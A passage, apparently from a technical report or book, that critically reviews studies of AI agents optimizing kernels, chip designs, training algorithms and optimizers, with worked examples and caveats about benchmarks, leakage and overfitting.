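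A rule that a search loop finds can still be easy to understand afterwards. For Google's data centers, AlphaEvolve wrote a formula that ranks the machines a job could run on. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

The formula gives a score of −3 if a job would take half of a machine's processor capacity and half of its memory. The score is about −10.1 if the job would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory. The lower score steers the job away from the second machine, where nearly all the processor capacity would be used and most of the memory would sit idle. The formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google preferred it to a policy trained by reinforcement learning because it worked better and engineers could read and debug it.

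Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes wider use of the system. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs, and its chief scientist Jeff Dean says the system proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the chip. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality, and the software company Schrödinger used it to train and run its models of forces between atoms about four times as fast. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers, and it became generally available in July 2026.

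These results are useful, but the announcement doesn't explain what changed in the code or how well tuned it was before. Removing an obvious bottleneck may be enough to double the speed. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so the search may have changed the model or its training as well as fitting the code to the hardware.

### Placing experts on chips

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs. If several popular experts share a GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it, so the software has to copy busy experts and move them between GPUs as demand changes. The program that plans these changes must also be fast.

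The open-source program from the AI company DeepSeek sorts the experts by load and gives each one to the least busy GPU with room. It does this one expert at a time in a slow Python loop. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, improved it with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, using two small Gemini 2.5 models. They also had access to a faster private program from a leading AI lab:

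| Program | Time to plan the moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source version | 540 ms |
| Private version from an AI lab | 19.6 ms |
| OpenEvolve's version | 3.7 ms |

All three balanced the load equally well in simulation. The two faster programs deal out the sorted experts in a zigzag. With loads of 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 and three GPUs, the first three experts go to GPUs 1, 2 and 3 and the next three to GPUs 3, 2 and 1, so every GPU gets a total load of 70. An expert's place in the sorted list determines its GPU, so the programs can calculate all the placements in one batch, and GPU libraries do such batch calculations very quickly.

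The zigzag uses the sizes of the loads only to sort them. With loads of 10, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 on two GPUs with three places each, it gives totals of 14 and 7, while DeepSeek's loop gives 12 and 9. How well the shortcut works therefore depends on how the loads decrease from the busiest experts to the least busy. It worked well on the demand patterns in the simulator, which Cheng and colleagues built from two datasets, but a model with a few dominant experts could need a different rule.

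Gemini is unlikely to have been trained on the private program, so OpenEvolve probably didn't copy it. But the zigzag is a familiar way to pick fair teams and may have been in the models' training data. At first it brought no improvement and sometimes made the balance worse. The large gain came later in the search, when the program used the zigzag in several stages of the calculation. The search also tried several ways to choose which experts to copy, including copying the least-used ones, before returning to the obvious rule of copying the overloaded ones. The whole search, including the failed attempts, took about five hours and cost less than $10.

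The follow-up *Let the Barbarians In*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports a still faster program, the best result from a search system called ShinkaEvolve. It ran in 1.51 ms, 13 times as fast as the private version. Averaged over three runs, however, ShinkaEvolve's combined score for speed and balance was 0.118 with GPT-5 and 0.120 with Gemini 3 Pro, both below the human baseline of 0.127. The best average was 0.134, from GPT-5 in a system called GEPA. One of GEPA's programs set the number of copies of each expert with a method that political scientists use to allot seats in a parliament. On another of the ten problems, moving data cheaply between cloud providers, no combination of system and model beat the human baseline on average.

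### How much a faster kernel is worth

Agarwal and colleagues asked how much such gains speed up a whole model. They first had language models write kernels for 56 single operations from KernelBench, a standard benchmark. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the operations, compared with 30.4% for the best open model, the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers rechecked every speed-up because KernelBench's own test can accept incorrect kernels. Twenty-two of GPT-5.6's kernels were correct and faster than the best standard version, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times.

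Some of these kernels exploit the structure of the problem. For example, the product of two upper-triangular matrices has only zeros below the diagonal. PyTorch, the standard library, computes the full product and then sets the lower half to zero, while GPT-5.6's kernel skips the lower half.

The benefit to the whole model depends on how much time the operation takes. If operation i accounts for a share sᵢ of the running time and a new kernel makes it σᵢ times as fast, the time saved is

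Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ)

The same formula connects Google's two figures for AlphaEvolve. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time. For that to cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured where real workloads spend their time. They counted matrix multiplication, convolution and FlashAttention as already optimal when NVIDIA's libraries or other expert code carried them out, and most of the remaining operations as open to improvement:

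| Workload | Already optimal | Open to improvement | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight Llama model, generating text | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | not given |
| DLRM recommender, making predictions | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.63% |

Recommenders look up many items in large tables, and those lookups offer more opportunities for fusion. GPT-5.6 beat the standard version on 5 of 12 recommender problems. In the best case, one kernel did eight table lookups and wrote the combined result directly, making it 6.9 times as fast as the standard sequence of separate steps.

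The projections for the Llama and Qwen models are probably too high, because they use the success rate and median speed-up from the recommender problems. With the KernelBench figures, the saving for the Llama model would be about 0.6%. But "already optimal" is too strong a label for the operations that Agarwal and colleagues treat as finished, since AlphaEvolve sped up two of them, a matrix multiplication by 23% and one version of FlashAttention by 32%. The multiplication kernel was Google's own code for its own chips, so NVIDIA's libraries may well have less room for improvement. A long search that uses timings also finds improvements that a model may miss when it writes a kernel in a few attempts.

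In another part of the study, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a model fits its code to the shape of the data by putting the exact array shapes in the prompt. This fixed a fault in kernels that process each number separately, but in 12 of 19 matrix multiplications the model used the same tiles as before.

Keeping the same tiles was often harmless, though it looks like a failure to use the information. When the researchers tried twelve tile settings on each of nine kernels, the model's usual setting was the best or within 2% of the best for seven of them, and the total gain from the search was 1.2%. But a habit that works well on common shapes doesn't show that the model knows why it works. In a clearer failure, a model was asked to speed up a kernel that ran 67 times slower than the standard version, but it returned the code unchanged. The study doesn't name the model used in these tests,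 so the results may not apply to GPT-5.6.

### Circuits for a given network

An agent can also design the circuit itself instead of writing code for an existing chip. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents build hardware for particular language models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families. The agents describe what the circuit computes and stores in each clock cycle. Software then maps this description onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

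The design must match a reference program exactly, down to the rounding of each number. It must also store the right information between tokens, so an agent has to know what its particular network stores and when each part changes. Every network in the benchmark stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for attention, and Qwen3.5 also has layers with a running state.

Mistakes in stored information can stay hidden for several steps. Suppose a circuit saves a result while the next component is busy, then saves it again because that component still hasn't taken it. The current token is correct, but the memory now contains an extra entry. In a small example that Wang and colleagues built, the stored data first went wrong at step 2, the scores for the next token at step 5 and the chosen token at step 6, so the circuit would have passed a test of only the first five tokens.

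Wang and colleagues ran 9,136 attempts with four agents. In one experiment they varied only the feedback from the practice tests. Some agents learned only that an output was wrong, while others saw the first stored number that differed from the reference. The more precise feedback raised every agent's success rate on every task, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points, and cut the agent time per successful design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

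The agents could evidently fix many of these faults once they knew where to look, but they couldn't trace a wrong output back to its cause, which would have required following the network's state through several steps. They also couldn't rely on trial and error the way AlphaEvolve does, because a full check of one of the smaller designs takes 162 minutes and an attempt at that design may last at most 12 hours.

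Wang and colleagues retested 69 of the successful designs with new token sequences and conditions, such as memory delays, and 45 failed within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered. In some of the failed sequences, the outputs were correct and only the stored data was wrong.

In a separate set of tasks, the agent starts with a correct circuit and has to make it at least 5% faster while using at most 2% more of the chip's logic. More than a third of these attempts ended without a correct design, even though each began with one. The overall score multiplies the success rates on the two kinds of task, so an agent that succeeded half the time on both would get 25 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 25, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored below 17.

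## Can they design better training algorithms?

A better loss or update rule can produce a better model from the same computing time, whereas a faster kernel produces the same model sooner. Every later training run can also reuse the improved loss or rule. So how much AI systems can speed up their own development depends partly on whether agents can improve training algorithms. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this.

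### Ten repositories and a hidden evaluator

The benchmark has ten research repositories, each with a working algorithm and a starting model. An agent gets four hours on one B300 GPU to read the code, change it and test its ideas on a proxy metric, which takes less compute than the final measurement it stands in for. The agent then submits only its edited source code. Chi and colleagues run this code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent could never query. If the run saves several copies of the model, they take the best of the last three. They run and score the repository's original code the same way.

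The final test data isn't always new to the agent. In the reward-model task, for example, the proxy uses 512 of the 2,985 comparisons in the final test.

The study covers six language models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna in Codex, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in Claude Code. All but Kimi K3 ran at several reasoning settings, which makes 29 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task once, for a total of 290 attempts.

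Because the ten metrics have different units, Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. A score of 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the repository's own algorithm, and 1 is the best value the metric can take. In one task, the agent has to remove 70% of the weights from the layers of OPT-6.7B, a language model, while keeping its *perplexity* low. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The repository's method gives 53.4, and one attempt reached 16.2. That looks like 71% of the way to 1. But the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell from 3.98 to 2.79, and its optimum is 0:

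(3.98 − 2.79) / 3.98 = 0.30

The attempt closed 30% of the distance, which gives a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

| Task | Metric | Original algorithm | Best of 29 attempts | Score of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a coding model | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.11 |
| Train a model to play Sokoban | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Distill a larger model into a smaller one | Contest mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% | 0.12 |
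| Train a reward model | Preferred answers identified | 74.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Train on human preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.41 |
| Train an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Make a model forget chosen facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| Generate molecules as graphs | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
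| Average 72 image models | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| Prune a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

The mean score was 0.166. Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250, which is 17% of the distance from the existing algorithms to the optimum. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, including 19 that returned no usable model. But about half of the 124 scored between 0.095 and 0.1, and because each was run only once, many of these may be ties with the existing algorithms.

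Two tasks, Sokoban and pruning, account for much of the average. Attempts on them averaged more than 0.3, while the mean for the other eight tasks was about 0.12. The high aesthetic score may also be inflated, because the network that scores the images in the final test also supplies the reward during training. A model can therefore raise its score by finding images that fool the network.

### What the scale leaves out

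The top of the scale is often out of reach. To get a perplexity of 1, OPT-6.7B would have to predict every word of the test text with certainty, which it can't do with all its weights, let alone with 30% of them. Similarly, a model with 1.5 billion weights won't learn to solve every problem in a hard programming benchmark in 12 hours of training. Closing 17% of the distance to the top could therefore be most of the possible improvement or very little of it.

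Gains also count for more than losses. An agent that halved performance on nine tasks and reached the optimum on the tenth would average 0.145 (nine scores of 0.05 and one of 1), which is higher than the 0.1 it would get if it left every repository unchanged.

Beating the original code doesn't always mean a submission has a better algorithm, either. The Sokoban repository's recipe finishes after 46 minutes, but agents are told to write a recipe that makes good use of the 12 hours, so a submission could beat the original just by training for longer.

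### What the agents changed

Chi and colleagues had a separate language model classify the edits in 263 submissions to find out whether agents had redesigned anything. The classifier distinguished changes to how training is run from changes to how the model learns. For the model with one weight, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.25 would be the first kind of change. Measuring the curvature and using it to set the learning rate would be the second kind, because that changes the update rule.

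In 141 of the 263 submissions, agents changed only how training was run, such as the hyperparameters or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed how the model learns. Most of those altered the loss (87) or added a new source of supervision (66), and some did both. Nearly all 263 changed how long training lasts or how often it saves, as the instructions practically required.

The submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. Without the Sokoban task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. As Chi and colleagues point out, this wasn't a randomized comparison. The stronger systems were more likely to make such changes. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. In Codex, the typical number of evaluations within the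 four hours also rose, from 4 to 16, so the agents had more chances to improve by trial and error. A cleaner test would take one agent at one setting and randomly forbid it to change the loss, data or update rule in half of its attempts.

### Diagnosing a failed pruning run

In the pruning task, an agent worked out why an algorithm had failed. The repository's method uses both a weight's size and its inputs to decide whether to keep it. A weight of 0.1 whose inputs are typically around 50 contributes about 5 to the next layer, while a weight of 1 with inputs around 2 contributes only about 2, so it is better to keep the smaller weight. The method works only if the program measures the inputs, or *activations*, at the right layer.

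One agent's first attempt had a perplexity of 572, more than ten times that of the original method. In its notes, the agent traced the problem to an earlier step that decides how many weights to remove from each layer. That step passed activations through the whole network and overwrote the first layer's input, so when pruning began, the program used activations from layer 31 to evaluate the weights in layer 0.

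Finding this bug requires knowing what the activations are for, because the code runs without an error and removes the right number of weights. But the fix only made the method work as intended. To get the perplexity down to about 13, the agent also retrained the remaining weights, first layer by layer and then all together, to imitate the original model. The rules allowed this well-known technique, called *distillation*, but the original method does no retraining, so much of the gain may come from the added training.

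### Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The repository trains a language model to play it by reinforcement learning, and the model solves 17% of the test puzzles. Five of the 29 attempts reached 100%.

The agents behind the perfect scores noticed that a program can solve these puzzles. They generated many boards, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. One also used DAgger, an established method that lets the model play, then adds each position it reaches to the training data with the correct move. This matters because a model trained only on perfect games never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

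Choosing imitation was good judgment, and a researcher who wanted a Sokoban player should do the same. But imitation isn't a better reinforcement-learning algorithm. It needs a solver, and people often use reinforcement learning because nobody can supply the correct moves.

### How GRPO decides what to reinforce

The Sokoban repository uses GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses and a program gives each one a reward. The *advantage* of response i is

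Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of eight responses is correct, then μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33. The correct response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. GRPO therefore already reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rare. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

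Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, used a search loop called POISE to redesign this calculation. Gemini 3 Pro proposes and implements a change, and POISE uses the new algorithm to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. Gemini then writes an analysis of the result, which it can use in later proposals. POISE tested 63 variants.

### A new name for the same number

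The first large gain came from a variant called AV-GRPO, which raised a weighted average of six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 50.9. Xia and colleagues attribute this to "analytic-variance scaling", which replaces σ with

√(mean of r² − μ²)

The variant calculates the same standard deviation in a different way, although they say it gives rare successes stronger updates. With one correct response in eight, it gives √(0.125 − 0.0156) = 0.33, as before. The variant also sets a minimum for σ, but with right-or-wrong rewards and eight responses, σ is either 0 or at least 0.33, so a small minimum would make no difference.

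This could look like progress because AV-GRPO largely undid a change made in its parent in the search. The parent had replaced each group's σ with one calculated over the whole batch, and had scored 44.2. AV-GRPO also penalized badly formatted answers more strictly and encouraged varied ones less, so either of these differences, or luck, could explain why it beat the original GRPO.

The next change did alter the calculation. When GRPO puts badly formatted responses in the same group as the others, a wrong answer can look good by comparison. Suppose a badly formatted response gets −1, a wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1, and a group contains four, three and one of these:

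| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage among valid responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted (4) | −1 | −0.90 | fixed penalty |
| Valid but wrong (3) | 0 | +0.54 | −0.58 |
| Correct (1) | 1 | +1.98 | +1.73 |

GRPO makes the three wrong answers more likely. The new variant, VM-AV-GRPO, calculates the mean and standard deviation from only the valid responses, with a small smoothing correction that the table omits, and gives invalid responses a fixed penalty. This sensibly fixes a real fault, and someone could predict its effect before training. VM-AV-GRPO scored 52.5, the best result of the search, but it too included other changes, such as an adjustment for the length of wrong answers.

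Other diagnoses were less successful. One variant applied a fixed penalty to groups in which every response was wrong, and scored 49.9. Gemini's analysis was that pushing all the wrong answers down equally gives the model no direction to move in. The revision based on this analysis scored 49.0.

VM-AV-GRPO beat GRPO by 4.6 points, and 3.3 of those came from solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems. The share solved at least once in 32 tries was 26.7% (8 problems) with GRPO and 43.3% (13 problems) with VM-AV-GRPO. GRPO's result on this contest may have been low by chance, since some variants that did worse overall solved 10 problems.

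Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random starts, and they chose the best variant by the same scores they report, which favors lucky runs. The real spread between runs is unknown, but if someone ran plain GRPO 63 times and the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best run would beat the average by about 4.7 points. All the variants trained the same small model on mathematics, so the study doesn't show whether the gains carry over to larger models or other subjects, as the researchers acknowledge.

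### Optimizers written in a small language

An optimizer is an update rule plus the values it stores between steps. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents write optimizers in a small programming language made for the purpose. One agent suggests an idea, a second writes programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth reviews the results. The compiler rejects programs that combine incompatible quantities, so they use no training time.

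The language also makes the designs easy to compare. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, takes about two lines:

```
m = beta * m + (1 - beta) * gradient
update = polar(m)
```

The first line keeps a running average of the gradients, known as *momentum*. The second replaces the update matrix with the nearest one that stretches every direction equally. For example, `polar` turns a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1 into one with entries 1 and 1. A direction with a weak but consistent gradient then gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient.

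The best discovery, RS-MR, first scales every row of m to the same length. For a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (1, 1), the rotation nearest to the first row alone is 0°, and the rotation nearest to the second alone is 45°. Muon gives 5.2° because the first row is much longer. Scaling the rows first gives 22.5°, halfway between 0° and 45°.

RS-MR then divides the matrix into blocks and uses a gate to shrink the update in blocks where it disagrees with the current gradient. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), an agreement of 0.3 keeps 88% of the update and −0.3 keeps 12%. A second, slower gate does the same based on the block's history. A "damping" step also divides the update by a number between 1.15 and 1.3, so it acts much like a slightly lower learning rate.

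Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The model reached 0.7984 bits per byte with RS-MR, 0.57% better than the 0.8029 it reached with Muon. RS-MR was ahead at all twelve checks during training and needed only 0.4% more memory for its stored quantities.

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the nine next-best discoveries also beat Muon, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. The search used models with at most 514 million weights, and the gain carried over to a larger one. It is less clear that the new formula caused the gain. The paper doesn't mention tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer, and RS-MR's gates can only shrink the update, so part of the gain could come from a smaller step size that would have helped Muon too. The test covers one dataset. It is also hard to tell how much the four agents contributed, because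 a results table lists all ten designs as discoveries by OpenEvolve, the open-source search loop.

### Repeating the search

*CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested each optimizer more thoroughly but on a much smaller problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote optimizers for a small transformer that learns to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and each optimizer's score was the average of three training runs with different random seeds. A reviewing agent rated every design for correctness and originality. The system paired and combined only designs that passed on both criteria, but other agents could repair the rest or develop them into new designs.

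Mroueh and colleagues ran this search four times, with short or detailed prompts and with or without a written theory for each design. With short prompts, the best approved optimizers reached losses of 1.766 and 1.778, well below the 2.442 of the standard optimizer Adam. With detailed prompts, no approved optimizer beat Adam. The three seeds are good evidence about the individual optimizers, but the success of the search depended on how detailed the prompts were.

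The best optimizer combined Muon's method with a gate that compares the directions of two updates, much as RS-MR does. Two separate projects arriving at this combination may mean that the idea is good, or that language models had read about the same public techniques.

Training runs for 10,000 steps on a small text, so a model can memorize it and get worse at predicting new passages. Mroueh and colleagues recognize this overfitting in a companion experiment on the same text. The standard transformer there finished with a validation loss of 4.86, worse than the 4.17 it would get by guessing equally among the text's 65 characters. If the optimizer study had the same problem, some of the winning optimizers may have had a low loss because their models memorized the text more slowly rather than learned better.

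### A result too good to be true

The companion experiment kept the optimizer fixed and changed how information flows between a transformer's layers. In one run, the best design had a validation loss of 0.0073. That means it gave the correct next character a probability of about 99.3%, which no model can do on unseen Shakespeare.

The published code suggests that the model's input could include the text it was supposed to predict. The code keeps four parallel versions, or *streams*, of the text and seems to regroup them in the wrong order. With two streams and the text CATS, memory would contain CATSCATS. The code should pair matching letters from the two streams to get CC, AA, TT and SS. If it instead cuts the sequence into neighbouring pairs, it gets CA, TS, CA and TS. At the first position, the model is supposed to predict A from C, but A is already in its input. The best design from the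 run with written theories regroups its streams correctly, and its loss was 1.69.

Mroueh and colleagues present the loss of 0.0073 as a breakthrough, and the reviewing agent gave the code 5 out of 5 for correctness. The agent also saw the benchmark results, so it could have noticed that the loss was impossible even without finding the cause. The optimizer study used an ordinary transformer, so this fault doesn't affect it.

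### Newer models build whole training systems

One way to catch such a leak is to have the model generate text. The next characters don't exist yet, so a model that relies on seeing them fails. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this by also requiring any language model that an agent trains to complete 500 private passages. A model that gets none right fails the task.

Three of the six tasks in Singularity-Bench involve training. In the first, an agent has 12 hours on four GB300 GPUs to design a language model and train it from scratch. In the second, it continues the training of an existing model with one billion weights, choosing the data and the method. Every submission then gets the same five hours of GRPO, and the score is the model's accuracy afterwards. In the third, the agent builds a reinforcement-learning system that teaches a model to fix software. This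 task forbids supervised fine-tuning and distillation, so the agent can't use the imitation approach that solved Sokoban.

The agents have no internet access and start from minimal code. Zhou and colleagues compare the agents' results with those of established human-built systems on the same hardware. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks and scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60.

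This is a much stronger result than Opus 5's 0.250 in AI4AI-Bench, but the two numbers measure different things. An agent in Singularity-Bench can win with faster kernels or lower numerical precision, because both let it train a larger model in 12 hours. Also, not all the human recipes were designed for such a short run. For the first task, Zhou and colleagues ran the published recipe of OLMo 2, an open language model, within the 12-hour limit. The Singularity-Bench result shows that one recent agent can build a complete, competitive training system, which is a harder engineering job than editing a repository, but it doesn't show that the agent found a better loss or update rule.

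### Do the discoveries work elsewhere?

An algorithm is more valuable if it works on problems that weren't used to discover it. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tiles passed a simple test of this by working on matrix shapes that the search hadn't used. There is less evidence of this kind for training algorithms. In AI4AI-Bench, for instance, each submission runs only in the repository that the agent edited.

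Mroueh and colleagues come closest to testing different kinds of problem. They repeated their optimizer search on four small classification tasks, averaging 32 training runs for each candidate. This time most winners were variations on Adam rather than Muon. The researchers' explanation is that Muon's matrix step suits the large weight matrices of a transformer but isn't worth the extra computation in a tiny network. That fits how Muon works, but these were new searches, and nobody ran the optimizers that had won on Shakespeare unchanged on the new tasks.

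Lion, an optimizer that an automated program search found in 2023, was one of the baselines for RS-MR. It finished at 0.920 bits per byte, behind both Muon and the standard AdamW (0.898). Lion may have needed a different learning rate, but in that case someone would have to retune it for each new model.

The most direct evidence of transfer is the Qwen3 test of the trained proposer described earlier, but that test used models similar to those the proposer had learned from.

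## Does success come from reasoning, memory or trial and error?

The code and score of a new design, such as the RS-MR optimizer, don't show whether it came from reasoning, memory or trial and error. To tell these apart, researchers have compared agents' methods with earlier human ones, and removed a model's knowledge or feedback to see what it can still do.

### Designs as lists of choices

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 327 human entries for six machine-learning tasks, such as recognizing bird species, labelling the emotions in a text and forecasting weather data. For each task, language models split the human methods into *modules*, parts that do the same job in different methods, and listed the choices people had made for each module. Human experts corrected the result. Each method can then be written as a list with one choice per module, and the possible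 lists form a *design space*. The distance between two methods is the number of modules where their choices differ.

A simplified, invented space for labelling emotions might have four modules:

| Module | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Loss | Treats all emotions equally | Gives rare emotions more weight | Gives rare emotions more weight |
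| Cutoff for reporting an emotion | Same for all emotions | Same for all emotions | Different for each emotion |
| Final prediction | One model | One model | Average of five models |

The agent's method differs from A in three modules and from B in two, so its distance from the nearest human method is 2. Hyperparameters don't count, so a copy of B with only the learning rate changed would have a distance of 0.

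Yang and colleagues tested six agents on the six tasks, with and without a folder of reference papers and code, for a total of 72 configurations. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are no longer the newest. In each configuration, the agent had 24 hours on one V100, an old GPU, and could submit up to ten methods for scoring.

Of the methods the agents submitted, 45.3% had a distance of 0 from a human method and another 28.4% had a distance of 1. Only 3.2% didn't fit into the design space. Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the emotion task. The winning margins on that task were only 0.3 to 1.2 points, and each agent's result was its best score on the test data. In all ten configurations, the best method combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain a little accuracy.

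### Does recombination count against reasoning?

The remaining 96.8% of methods lay within the space of human designs, but this figure may understate the agents' originality. When an agent made a new choice for an existing module, Yang and colleagues added that choice to the space. A method with a new loss function would therefore still count as inside the space, which already had a module for the loss. A better measure of originality is the share of individual choices that no human method had used, which was 4.7%.

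Even a method built from familiar parts can require reasoning. Taking the logarithm of a feature is an old idea, but using it for a linear model and leaving it out for a decision tree takes some knowledge of how both work. The parts can also be combined in many ways. Five modules with six options each give 7,776 methods, and people will have tried only a small fraction of them.

The study has no comparable figure for new human work, so it can't show that agents recombine more than people do. The 327 human entries all lie inside the space because Yang and colleagues built the space from them. For a fair comparison, they could build it from papers published before a certain date, then measure how far later human papers and the agents' methods are from those earlier papers. Many of the later human papers would probably fall inside the space too, because most human papers change one or two parts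 of an existing method.

The exact matches are better evidence of memory, especially because the agents looked up little. Agents searched for existing methods for their task in only two of the 60 configurations with internet access, and those with a reference folder opened 5.4% of its contents. The familiar designs therefore came mostly from the models' weights, although an agent can also arrive at a standard design because it is the obvious choice.

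Moving further from human designs rarely helped. Codex and a search system called MLEvolve both used GPT-5.5, but MLEvolve's methods were much less conventional, with 57.2% differing from the nearest human method in at least three modules. MLEvolve also came last overall. None of the 23 methods outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its task. Moving further did help in weather forecasting, where the best method differed from the nearest human one in three modules and had an error of 0.207, compared with 0.217 for the best human method.

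### Blocking the memory of an algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly by trying to remove it. They used *unlearning*, which here means training a model until it no longer reveals an algorithm when asked about it. They then gave the model a programming problem that needs an equally fast algorithm, and let it run code and revise its answer.

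They did this for 20 well-known algorithms and three small models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Before unlearning, two of the models could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, there were 9 algorithms that none of the three recovered, even with 128 attempts at each. The models did better on simpler algorithms, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 55.5% of its attempts. When the prompt explained the missing algorithm step by step, this model's average success rate rose from 30.1% to 72.5%, so it could still write many of the programs but had trouble coming up with the method.

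Unlearning is imprecise and can distort the result in either direction. Some knowledge may survive. For example, the same Qwen model still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 28% of its answers to direct questions. Unlearning can also damage a model's general reasoning. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest cost, its score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2% to 53.3%. That damage may partly explain why it failed to reinvent the algorithm, which few people would reinvent either.

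A second experiment stopped four models, including the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, from writing the algorithm's name, without changing their weights. The success rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points although the models had lost no knowledge, so writing the name seems to help a model retrieve the method. The share of algorithms that the models solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%, so they could still solve most of them without the name, but less reliably.

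### Tuning a training script

Ferreira and colleagues also compared classical search methods, including TPE and CMA-ES, which have no knowledge of machine learning. They gave each method 24 hours of training time to tune the script described earlier, and repeated this three times.

*TPE* sorts past runs into a good group and the rest, then looks for values that are more common in the good group. If learning rates near 0.04 make up 30% of the good runs and 10% of the others, TPE favours them because they are three times as common among the good runs. *CMA-ES* draws its settings from a bell-shaped distribution. It moves the centre towards settings that worked and stretches the distribution in directions that led to better results. If deeper networks keep doing better with lower learning rates, the distribution stretches diagonally, so it tends to pair greater depth with a lower learning rate.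 Neither method has any information about what depth or a learning rate does.

Some agents chose values for the same fourteen hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the training script. The score is in bits per byte, and every method started from settings that scored about 0.991:

| Method | Average best score (lower is better) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
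| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent choosing hyperparameters, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

The agent that used Opus 4.6 to edit code performed about as well as TPE, as their scores differed by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between repeated runs. TPE has no built-in knowledge of transformers, so the agent's score alone is not evidence of understanding. TPE did have some human help, though, as Ferreira and colleagues chose the range of values it could try for each hyperparameter.

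### Why running out of memory mattered

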